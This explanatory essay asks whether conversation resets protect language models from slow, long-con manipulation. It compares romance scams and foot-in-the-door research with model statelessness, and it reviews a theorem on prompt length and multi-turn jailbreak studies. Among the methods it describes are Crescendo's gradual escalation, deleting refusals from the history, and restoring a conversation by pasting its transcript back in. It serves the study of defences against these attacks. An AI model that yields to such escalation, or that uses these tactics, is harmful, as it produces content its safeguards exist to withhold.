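# Whether conversation resets protect language models against long-con manipulation

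## What are a long con and a conversation reset?

A long con is manipulation in which the manipulator builds trust or collects small concessions over time before asking for what they wanted from the start. The term comes from fraud against people, but people also try to manipulate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware, and some users try to persuade them to comply anyway. An input or conversation that gets a model to produce what it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

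A conversation reset removes the conversation history from the text that a model works on. The model then begins the new conversation with nothing left over from the last one, unless someone supplies it. This difference from human victims seems to matter a great deal, since nobody can do the equivalent to a person. Whether a reset protects the model depends on what a long con needs in order to work and on exactly what the reset removes.

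### The long con on a person

Romance-baiting scams are the best-documented modern case. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors, from the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams, as well as five victims. An operator first makes contact, perhaps by pretending to text a wrong number, and learns about the target's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. Over weeks or months of frequent messages, the operator builds a friendship or romance and gradually hints at financial expertise. The operator raises the subject of money seriously only after gaining the target's trust. The victim puts a small amount into a fraudulent trading platform, watches it grow, and can often withdraw some of it. The operators then press for larger and more urgent investments, which the victim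 never gets back.

*Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026), which draws on 26 of the scammers' instruction manuals, describes a further step before the investments begin. The scammer asks for something small, such as a gift, to see whether the victim will comply. IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, put 2025 losses at $8.6 billion for investment fraud of all kinds and $929 million for confidence and romance fraud.

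Gressel and colleagues found that in one compound division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. When a victim was ready, the worker had to pass the conversation to a senior operator, who took the money. The trust survives this handover because the victim remembers the earlier conversations. A long con therefore depends on the victim's memory, even when the manipulator changes partway through.

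Psychologists have closely studied one part of the long con, the small commitment that comes before the large request. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named it the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify the household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who got only the large request. The rate was 33.3% among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, and 27.8% among those who had only heard the caller introduce himself. Familiarity with the caller therefore had little effect, and most of the increase in compliance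 came from actually doing the small favour.

In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 16.7% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76.0% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. When the first request concerned a different issue, or was for a petition rather than a sign, 47 or 48% still agreed, even though a different person made the second request.

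Later researchers have found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by James Dillard and colleagues, put the correlation between receiving the small request and complying with the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. On the same scale, Freedman and Fraser's own results come to about 0.32 for the soap questions and 0.59 for the lawn signs. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 37 effects from studies with charitable or helpful requests and found a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, or a correlation of roughly 0.21, which is a middling effect for social psychology. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

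Two details in these reviews matter more for language models than the average effect does. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the time between the two requests, so whatever the first favour changes in a person seems to last. They also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic. In a second meta-analysis, of 132 effects, Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had begun with a bad act had no reliable tendency to go on to further bad acts. If anything, they made up for it when they had the chance to do something good. These experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that small wrongs lead a person into larger ones, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about a model making one small concession after another. Romance-baiting fits the evidence better, since the victim never has to do anything that feels wrong. The human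 research gives a reason to test gradual escalation on models, but those tests are still needed.

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that the first request may set off. They include self-perception (people who have helped once see themselves as helpful), the wish to be consistent, commitment, and reactance, which is irritation at feeling pushed. All six work only if the first request has left some trace in the person by the time the second arrives.

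### Why a language model keeps no such trace

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training and that do not change while people use the model. Its input is text split into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. All the text available to the model when it produces a reply is called its context.

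This can be put in one expression,

p(y | x, c),

which is the probability of the reply y, given the question x and the earlier history c. Question and history together make up the context, along with any standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The weights do not appear among the symbols because they fix the function p itself. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use this notation to define a shift in a model's stated beliefs. They compare p(y | x, ∅), the answers to a question with no history before it, with p(y | x, c), the answers to the same question after a debate, say, or a long stretch of reading.

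Since p stays fixed, the earlier turns of a conversation (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) can affect the next reply only through c. Once c is empty, the distribution of replies is p(y | x, ∅), whatever c contained before. Suppose one user has spent fifty turns flattering a model and another has never spoken to it. If both open a new conversation and send the same message, they have the same chance of getting any particular reply. The two replies may still differ, but only because the software draws tokens at random.

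Language models are stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from a conversation unless someone supplies its text again. A chat model seems to remember what the user said ten minutes ago because the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tells programmers in its documentation that its interface is stateless and that they must always send the full history. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short while so that the programmer sends only the new messages, but the model still needs the earlier text in its context.

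According to the same documentation, the earlier replies in the history therefore need not have come from Claude. A stateless model has only the transcript it is given, so it can't check a claim like "you agreed to this yesterday" against its own memory, as a person could.

### Four operations that go by the name of reset

People use "reset" loosely, for at least four operations that do quite different things to c.

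| Operation | What happens to the history c | What can still affect the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new conversation | c becomes empty | No earlier turn |
| Cutting old turns | The oldest turns drop out and the latest ones stay | The latest turns |
| Compaction | A summary takes the place of c | Whatever the summary kept |
| Verbal reset | c stays, and a request to start over joins it | The entire conversation |

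Of these, only opening a new conversation fully empties c. It also ends the session, which is the continuous conversation that began with an empty history.

Software cuts old turns mainly to make room when a conversation has grown too long. This is a weak defence against gradual escalation, where someone approaches a refused request through smaller steps within one conversation. The early turns are harmless, so cutting from the front discards them and leaves the turns in which the manipulator has got furthest.

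Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, often written by the same model that took part in the conversation, so that the model can keep working. Whether the manipulation carries over depends on what the summary includes. A summary that reads "the user is a nurse and has explained why she needs this" keeps the belief the manipulator wanted the model to hold, but drops the forty turns in which a careful reader might have noticed that the story kept changing.

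A verbal reset is a request, from the user or a supervising program, that the model forget what went before. The model may answer that it is starting afresh. But the old turns are still in the context and still enter the computation of every token, so p(y | x, c) becomes p(y | x, c′), where c′ is slightly longer than c, rather than p(y | x, ∅). Experiments are needed to determine which of these operations undo an influence in practice.

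### What even a complete reset leaves in place

Even if c is empty, the manipulator remembers which requests the model refused, which wording nearly worked, and what the model revealed, and can write the next x accordingly. A reset stops the first conversation from affecting the second reply directly, but the first conversation can still affect it through what the manipulator learned and used in the new question. Workers in the fraud compounds similarly have to extract "key information" in the first few conversations, which the team uses to decide whether to continue with a target. A human victim also learns about the manipulator over repeated conversations, whereas after a reset only the manipulator retains what was learned.

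Saved memories also survive a reset. Many assistants have memory, notes or files that the system saves in one session and adds to the context of later ones. If m is this saved material, a new conversation starts from p(y | x, m) instead of p(y | x, ∅), so anything a manipulator got into m carries over.

A reset leaves the model's weights unchanged. The conversation didn't alter them either, which is reassuring, but every weakness that training left in the model is still there in the next session. An attack that needs no history will therefore work as well in a new conversation as in an old one. Conversations can influence the weights if the developer later trains a model on records of them. This happens much more slowly, and starting a new chat doesn't prevent it.

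### How much history fits into one conversation

Models used to undergo something like a reset automatically, because they could take in so little text. The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's overview page for a model released in September 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists 1 million tokens, nearly five hundred times as many. Less expensive models also have large windows. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 also have 1 million tokens when subscribers chat with them, several somewhat older models have 500,000, and the rest have 200,000.

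Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens per page. That is also a fair guess at the length of an ordinary turn, meaning a question of two or three sentences and a reply of several paragraphs. On that assumption, GPT-3 could take in about five turns, so if someone tried to build trust over a longer exchange, the beginning would have dropped out of the window before they made their real request. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 turns, and one of a million holds 2,500. Someone who exchanged fifty turns a day with a model would need seven weeks to fill the larger window, which is within the range of the courtship in a romance-baiting scam. With turns as short as text messages, it would take longer.

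A task can continue after the context window fills. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 can stay focused over millions of tokens on long tasks, and that it does better work when it can consult its own notes. A one-million-token window cannot hold all of that, so some information from early in the task has to reach later steps through notes or summaries.

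## Why would a reset stop slow manipulation?

The argument that resets protect a model against a long con has four premises:

1. Any influence that a manipulator has gained over the model lies in the context.
2. A reset removes that influence from the context.
3. The long con needs more influence than a single conversation can hold.
4. After a reset, the manipulator cannot cheaply put the influence back.

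If all four premises hold, the manipulator has to start over in each conversation and never gets far enough to succeed. The first two premises concern the software, and on their own they show only that every conversation begins from the same point. That doesn't stop a manipulator who can finish within one conversation or carry progress into the next one.

### Where the argument could fail

The first premise is true of a bare language model, but not once a product saves notes between sessions or the developer trains the model on its conversations. It is false of people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers went back to 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation in which an AI or a human had tried to change their attitudes. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which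 is too small to distinguish from zero. So a conversation can still have a small effect on a person's attitudes months later, after most of the change has worn off.

The second premise is true of opening a new conversation but not of a verbal reset. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), verbal resets restored the model's original behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

The third premise can fail in two ways. A single conversation may be long enough for a complete long con, which is plausible now that a context window can hold weeks of chat. Or the manipulator may need hardly any build-up. In *PsychJail* (2026), an automated attacker that could use several turns of persuasion usually succeeded on the first turn against each of the four models tested. Its training had rewarded early success, so this result shows that build-up is unnecessary, but not that it doesn't help.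 *ADVERSA* (2026) describes 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each, and all four jailbreaks among them came in the first or second round. That is a very small sample, but when an attack works on the first turn, there is no earlier conversation for a reset to erase.

### Putting the influence back

A fraudster whose victim lost all memory of them would have to win the victim's trust again. But a chat's history is text, so anyone who kept a copy can supply it again after a reset.

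How well a reset works depends on who assembles the context. Programmers who use a model through an API usually assemble it themselves, because requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are stateless. This lets them reset a conversation completely, but they can also restore it in the same way they would continue it, and its influence is then as strong as it was before the reset.

In an ordinary chat application, the company's software assembles the history and the user can only write messages. A user can still paste yesterday's transcript into today's first message, but the hidden labels that mark who is speaking will then attribute the model's old replies to the user. If models relied heavily on these labels, a pasted promise would influence them much less than a promise in the model's own turn.

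There is some evidence that resets don't stop slow manipulation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which speaker label enclosed a piece of text. They used identical text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. When the labels were correct, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, that figure was still 85%, and the probability of "user" was only 2%, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. These figures measure internal activity in one harmless chat, although the team found similar results for other kinds of speaker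 and in other models.

Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *M2S* (2025) reports that jailbreak conversations condensed into a single message worked about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. However, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can notice replies that someone else has written in their name, or return to their usual answer without mentioning it. This resistance was partial, and a model should find less to notice in a genuine old transcript, because it wrote those replies itself.

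The fourth premise is therefore false for most people who talk to a model directly and keep their transcripts. It is more plausible for a manipulator with little control over the new context, such as someone who can reach the model only through a document it happens to read.

### Longer windows and the worst case

Whatever a manipulator can do in a short conversation, they can also do where a long one is allowed. Take a fixed harmful request, and let h(c) be the probability that the model fulfils it after the history c. Let W(n) be the highest value of h(c) among all histories of at most n tokens. Every history that fits into 200,000 tokens also fits into a million, so the second maximum covers everything in the first and more besides. Hence

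W(200,000) ≤ W(1,000,000).

If the model is otherwise the same, a longer context window cannot improve the worst case, so a reset that keeps conversations short cannot make the worst case within a conversation worse.

The two sides of the inequality may be equal, and they will be if some short message already gets the model to comply every time. The inequality also applies only to the worst case, not to the average of h(c) over the conversations people actually have. Suppose a user mentions early on that they want to hurt someone, chats about other things for an hour, and then asks an innocent-sounding question. A model with a short window has lost the remark by then, while a model with a long window still has it and may refuse. The longer window could make the average conversation safer, even though the worst case includes conversations in which the user never made the remark.

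We also can't conclude that models have become easier to manipulate as their context windows have grown. GPT-3 and Claude Fable 5.1 are different functions p, trained differently, and a well-trained model with a window of a million tokens could behave better in the worst case than a poorly trained one with a window of 2,048.

### A theorem on prompt length

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved the stronger result that, under their assumptions, a long enough prompt (the text the user supplies) can make a model behave about as badly as its worst component.

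They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, an ill-behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved writer before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. The text in the context then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. After a text s, the log-odds of the ill-behaved writer (the logarithm of its weight divided by the other's) are

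log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

The first term is the starting point, and the second measures how much better the text fits the ill-behaved writer than the other writer. The main assumption is that the two writers are "distinguishable", meaning that each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved writer raises the second term by more than some fixed amount β on average, however much text there is already. Then n such sentences add more than βn on average, so a large enough n outweighs any starting point, provided α is not exactly zero.

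For the full result, Wolf and colleagues score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 to +1, and assume that the ill-behaved writer's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt whatever. They prove that a prompt then exists which brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, for any small ε, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

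Making bad behaviour rarer helps very little because α appears inside a logarithm. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If training made α another billion times smaller, the formula would give about nine. The first set of values lies within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

A second theorem covers conversations, where the model's own replies become part of the context. Early in a conversation these replies mostly come from the well-behaved writer, so they count as evidence for it, and the user has to outweigh them. By the paper's estimates, this takes 1.5 to 3 extra sentences from the user for each sentence of reply. On this theory, manipulating a model is harder through a conversation than through one long message, though most people would expect gradual escalation to make it easier. It also means that a reset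 removes the model's refusals from the context along with the manipulator's progress.

To test the mechanism, the team trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and gave sentences it generated to the original. The original turned disagreeable too, after roughly the three sentences the theory predicted. A standing instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues remark that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as guardrails. This is the third premise in mathematical form, since a manipulator who needs more sentences than the conversation allows will fail. But if three or nine sentences are enough, by their own numbers, a limit short enough to be safe would make the conversation too short to be useful.

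There are good reasons to doubt that the theorem describes real attacks closely. Treating the model as a mixture is a mild assumption, since one can split any such distribution into a better and a worse part. It is more demanding to assume that nasty sentences keep providing evidence about which writer is at work, however long the text gets. A well-behaved writer might also produce nasty sentences in the right setting, such as when continuing a nasty character's dialogue in a novel, and each further one would then be weaker evidence. The paper has a version in which β shrinks as the text gets longer, but the required length then follows a different formula. Nobody can extract the two writers from an actual model either, which is why the experiment used a specially trained copy. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and one disagreeable sentence is far less than several pages of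 working instructions for something dangerous.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, avoid this last problem by working with longer passages. They split a request into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user words it), and they let the attacker change only the query. Their crucial assumption is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible. Under their framework, it follows that some wordings of the request will succeed. This argument doesn't depend on the conversation's length, so if the weakness is a matter of wording, a reset after every message would not remove it.

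### Does influence add up or fade?

In the theorem, influence grows by a steady amount with each sentence. A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose the log-odds of the model complying with a harmful request start at −5, a probability of 0.7%, and each turn of manipulation adds 0.5. After t turns the log-odds are L = −5 + 0.5t, and the probability of compliance is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which is 7.6% after five turns and 50% after ten.

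Now suppose that only 80% of the earlier influence survives each turn. If I is the influence so far, the next turn changes it to 0.8I + 0.5. Growth stops when the loss equals the gain, at 0.2I = 0.5, so the influence never exceeds 2.5. The log-odds then never rise above −2.5, and compliance never exceeds 7.6%, however long the conversation lasts.

| Turns | Compliance if influence adds up | Compliance if 80% survives each turn |
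|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 7.4% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 7.6% |

How much a reset helps depends on how much influence persists from turn to turn. In the first case, a reset every five turns holds compliance at 7.6% when it would otherwise approach certainty. In the second case, it only lowers the ceiling from 7.6% to 3.5%. Neither figure is safe if the manipulator can keep asking. The ceiling is also sensitive to how quickly influence fades. It rises to 50% if 90% of the influence survives each turn, and to 99.3% if 95% survives.

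Earlier turns still matter for a while. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested whether a behaviour a model had shown in one turn would recur, and found that the latest turn helped most to predict this, but the turns two and three back also helped. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), the same mild remark from a user got different responses depending on what the user had disclosed before. After a series of deeply personal disclosures, one model treated the user's ordinary explanation as a "shield" against their real feelings. The effect becomes faint over longer stretches. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) removed single sentences from talks and fiction and measured how well the later text could still be predicted. About 90% of nearby sentences helped. With no sharp cut-off, the share fell to 55 to 60% for sentences more than 500 tokens back, compared with the roughly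 50% that would seem to help by chance if they had no influence.

Persistence alone does not show that influences add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come closest to measuring the toy model. They gave small open models up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as, for instance, a narcissist would, and tracked how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The log-odds followed

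b + gN^k,

where b is the negative starting point, N the number of examples, g the strength of the evidence, and k a number between 0 and 1. Each example therefore adds less than the one before, but there is no ceiling. If g were 0.5 and k were 0.5, a model that started at −5 would reach even odds after 100 examples instead of ten. The probability itself stays low for a long time and then rises quickly around a tipping point, which the fitted formula predicted very well (a correlation of 0.97). *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a formula of the same kind for models that learn the structure of a network from examples. By this account the third premise holds in a short window and fails in a long one. However, the researchers had written all the assistant's earlier answers themselves, and every one pointed in the same direction. A manipulator in a live conversation also has to contend with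 the model's refusals.

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while later instructions conflicted more and more with those rules. On each turn, they measured how far the model's word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. This distance levelled off. They also found a negative slope between the distance on one turn and its change on the next, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back.

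The slopes for the two Llama models were −1.05 and −1.43, whereas 80% survival in the toy example would give −0.2. A slope near −1 means that the distance on one turn barely predicts the distance on the next, which would also happen if the distance varied randomly around a fixed level. The experiment is decent evidence against runaway drift, but weak evidence that anything pulls the models back. It also lasted only eight turns, and nobody asked the models for anything they had been trained to refuse.

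## How often does gradual escalation succeed within one conversation?

Jailbreak experiments ask models for things that their developers trained them to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that an attack gets the model to fulfil. A judge, usually another language model, decides which replies count. In 2024, gradual escalation worked on nearly all test requests, given a few attempts. On the newer models that researchers have tested, it works on a minority of requests, though the share depends a great deal on the judge and the number of attempts.

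### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. All three authors work at Microsoft, and they presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

A Crescendo conversation starts with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers to what the model has just written. The user may never state the harmful request, and the model writes most of the sensitive text. The researchers liken this to the foot-in-the-door technique. The two look similar from the outside, though escalation may work on a model for a different reason.

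They first tried it by hand on seven chat systems and models, including ChatGPT and Claude 3, with ten forbidden tasks and at most four attempts at each. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task, although in two of these a separate filter caught the finished reply. The total counts all tasks equally, though they varied a lot in seriousness. One was a manual for an incendiary weapon, and another was a profanity-filled rant about inflation.

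The team then automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote the user's side of the conversation, reading each reply before composing the next message. Each task got ten independent runs of at most ten rounds. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused question and the refusal from the history and tried a different question, up to ten times. Because this keeps refusals out of the context, the user doesn't have to outweigh them, which the theorem of Wolf and colleagues would otherwise require.

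On 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, Russinovich and colleagues found that Crescendo had an average success rate of 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. Four earlier methods reached between 22.0% and 40.0% on GPT-4, and between 24.0% and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro, which matches the gap divided by Crescendo's success rate. In percentage points, the lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

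Those rates are averages over all the runs. Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten runs for 49 of the 50 tasks on GPT-4 and all 50 on Gemini Pro. By that measure, the best earlier method was only 12 percentage points behind on GPT-4 and 8 on Gemini Pro. For 100 requests from HarmBench, a second public collection, Crescendo's average success rate on GPT-4 was 63.2%, but at least one run succeeded for 91% of the requests.

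The attacks were also short. For 15 tasks on each of five models, the paper lists the smallest number of turns that a successful run needed. Three of the 75 combinations never succeeded. Of the other 72, 62 needed three turns or fewer, including 13 that took a single message and so involved no escalation. Only five needed more than five turns. These figures are for the shortest successes in ten runs, so a typical success took longer. When the team allowed 20 rounds instead of ten on GPT-4, success rose for several of the difficult tasks.

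Russinovich and colleagues say that a system without conversation history may resist Crescendo better, but that a chat product needs that history. Because these attacks are so short, a reset would have to come after every turn or two to interrupt them.

### Human attackers

People can also do this quickly. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers (people who test systems by attacking them) a chat window and 30 minutes for each of 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, each starting from scratch. They attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each with a different defence added.

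The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against a defence called CYGNET. The paper that introduced CYGNET had reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks it covered. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the other three defences, and the red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the six combined. The red-teamers' successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The team published the successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation.

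We can't attribute the whole difference to the extra turns, because the attackers differed too. The automated attacks were programs limited to a single message, while the red-teamers were skilled people who could use several turns, and a colleague sometimes took over when they failed. Li and colleagues themselves urge caution about the comparison. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try with only one, so we don't know how many of those turns they needed. For the M2S experiments in *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took their conversations from this same dataset and condensed each into a single message.

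### Models released in 2026

Newer models resist gradual escalation better. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) reports results for six models and two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker. An open model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote the attacker's messages, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Each attack had five turns to get the model to fulfil one of 159 HarmBench requests, and failed attacks got up to five more.

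| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, up to 10 | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

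The first two models date from 2024 and 2025, and the other four from 2026. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger attack succeeded on about one request in seven within five turns. That rate is far below Crescendo's on the 2024 models, but still high for requests the model should never fulfil.

The extra turns also give some evidence on whether influence adds up. X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna in the first five turns, and on 9.5% of the remaining requests in the next five. For ActorBreaker, the figures were 8.2% and 7.5%. In the toy example where influence adds up, compliance rises much faster in the second five turns than in the first, but this did not happen on any of the six models. The comparison is a little unfair because the requests left after five turns are the harder ones. Some of the conversations had probably also gone wrong by then, since Wei and colleagues did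 better when they continued from a shortened history. Still, a limit of five turns would have held X-Teaming to 13.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of 22.0%, at least until the attacker opened a new conversation.

Cisco compared single-message attacks with multi-turn ones on commercial models. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, so a model that looks nearly safe against single messages may be much less safe in a conversation. For three other models, however, the single-message rate was more than 15 points higher than the multi-turn rate. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, which lets the model work through a request before answering.

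Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor in the company's own multi-turn tests. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The safety instructions that Anthropic places before conversations on claude.ai improved its behaviour in both kinds of test.

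OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In the company's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Those tests were not specifically about gradual escalation, so their results aren't comparable to the rates in the table.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

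These percentages don't show a reliable trend because they come from attacks with different budgets and different judges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter. It rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench requests under two conditions. In the first, each attack kept its original settings and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the second, each attack could have at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and it could not start over after failing.

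The team also changed the scoring. Each attack came with its own judge, and the researchers compared that judge's verdicts with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to agree. These were the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
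| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack has a very high success rate in the first column and a rather low one in the last, against the same model. Crescendo rises from last place to second between those columns. The attack named after the foot-in-the-door technique succeeded almost as often with a smaller budget, but most of its successes disappeared under the stricter scoring, so its own judge had been accepting many replies that at least one other judge rejected.

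It is hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded. When Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it sometimes judged that a reply fulfilled the harmful task but did not mark it as a success because the reply was unsafe. They added a second GPT-4 judge to overrule such verdicts, and they acknowledge that it also made some mistakes.

The last column isn't the true rate either, because one mistaken verdict among the three judges is enough to throw out a real success, and a determined attacker won't stop after ten exchanges. But it compares all the attacks and models under the same conditions. Under these conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5, which is good evidence that GPT-5 is more resistant to gradual escalation. Zhang and colleagues caution that some of the resistance of commercial models may come from filters and monitoring around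 the model.

X-Teaming's results need the same care. The attack scored 31.8% on GPT-5 with the small budget and 13.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Some of that difference may reflect progress, but the first test allowed up to ten exchanges and the second only five turns. With up to ten turns, the attack reached 22.0% on Luna.

The published attacks are also not the best possible. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into an attack that beat both on 19 of 21 models. All these rates therefore measure what particular attackers achieved, and the worst case, W(n), may be considerably worse.

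### How much of the context window an attack takes

Ha and colleagues counted the tokens in the MHJ conversations, including the model's replies up to the final request, and found an average of 2,732. Two other collections of multi-turn jailbreaks averaged 5,331 and 1,689. With 5.4 user messages per MHJ conversation, that is about 500 tokens per turn, more than the 400 assumed earlier for ordinary chat. At that rate, five turns take about 2,500 tokens and ten take about 5,000. A long final answer might add a thousand.

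OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with context windows of about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the version. The table shows how much of each window such an attack would fill.

| Context window | Five turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens (GPT-3, 2020) | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8,000 tokens (GPT-4, 2023) | 31% | 63% |
| 32,000 tokens (larger GPT-4, 2023) | 8% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 tokens (Claude Fable 5.1, 2026) | 0.25% | 0.5% |

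Long context windows therefore did not create the problem, since a ten-turn escalation already fitted easily into the window of the smaller version of GPT-4. To exclude even a three-turn attack, a developer would have to cut the window to less than 1,500 tokens, which is shorter than GPT-3's and too short for most current uses of these models.

The estimate of 500 tokens per turn is too low for models that write long answers or keep their reasoning in the context. Russinovich and colleagues tested a defence that made GPT-4 write out its thoughts at every turn, and they could run 20 rounds but not 30, partly because the longer conversation would not fit into 32,000 tokens. But even at 1,500 tokens per turn, a ten-turn attack would take 15,000 tokens, which the version of GPT-4 with the larger context window could hold in 2023.

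Longer context windows may still matter for much slower manipulation. Even the 50 exchanges that Zhang and colleagues allowed would fill only 2.5% of a million-token window. None of these experiments tested building trust over hundreds of turns, so we can't infer from their success rates whether a patient manipulator would do better than one who escalates within 15 minutes.

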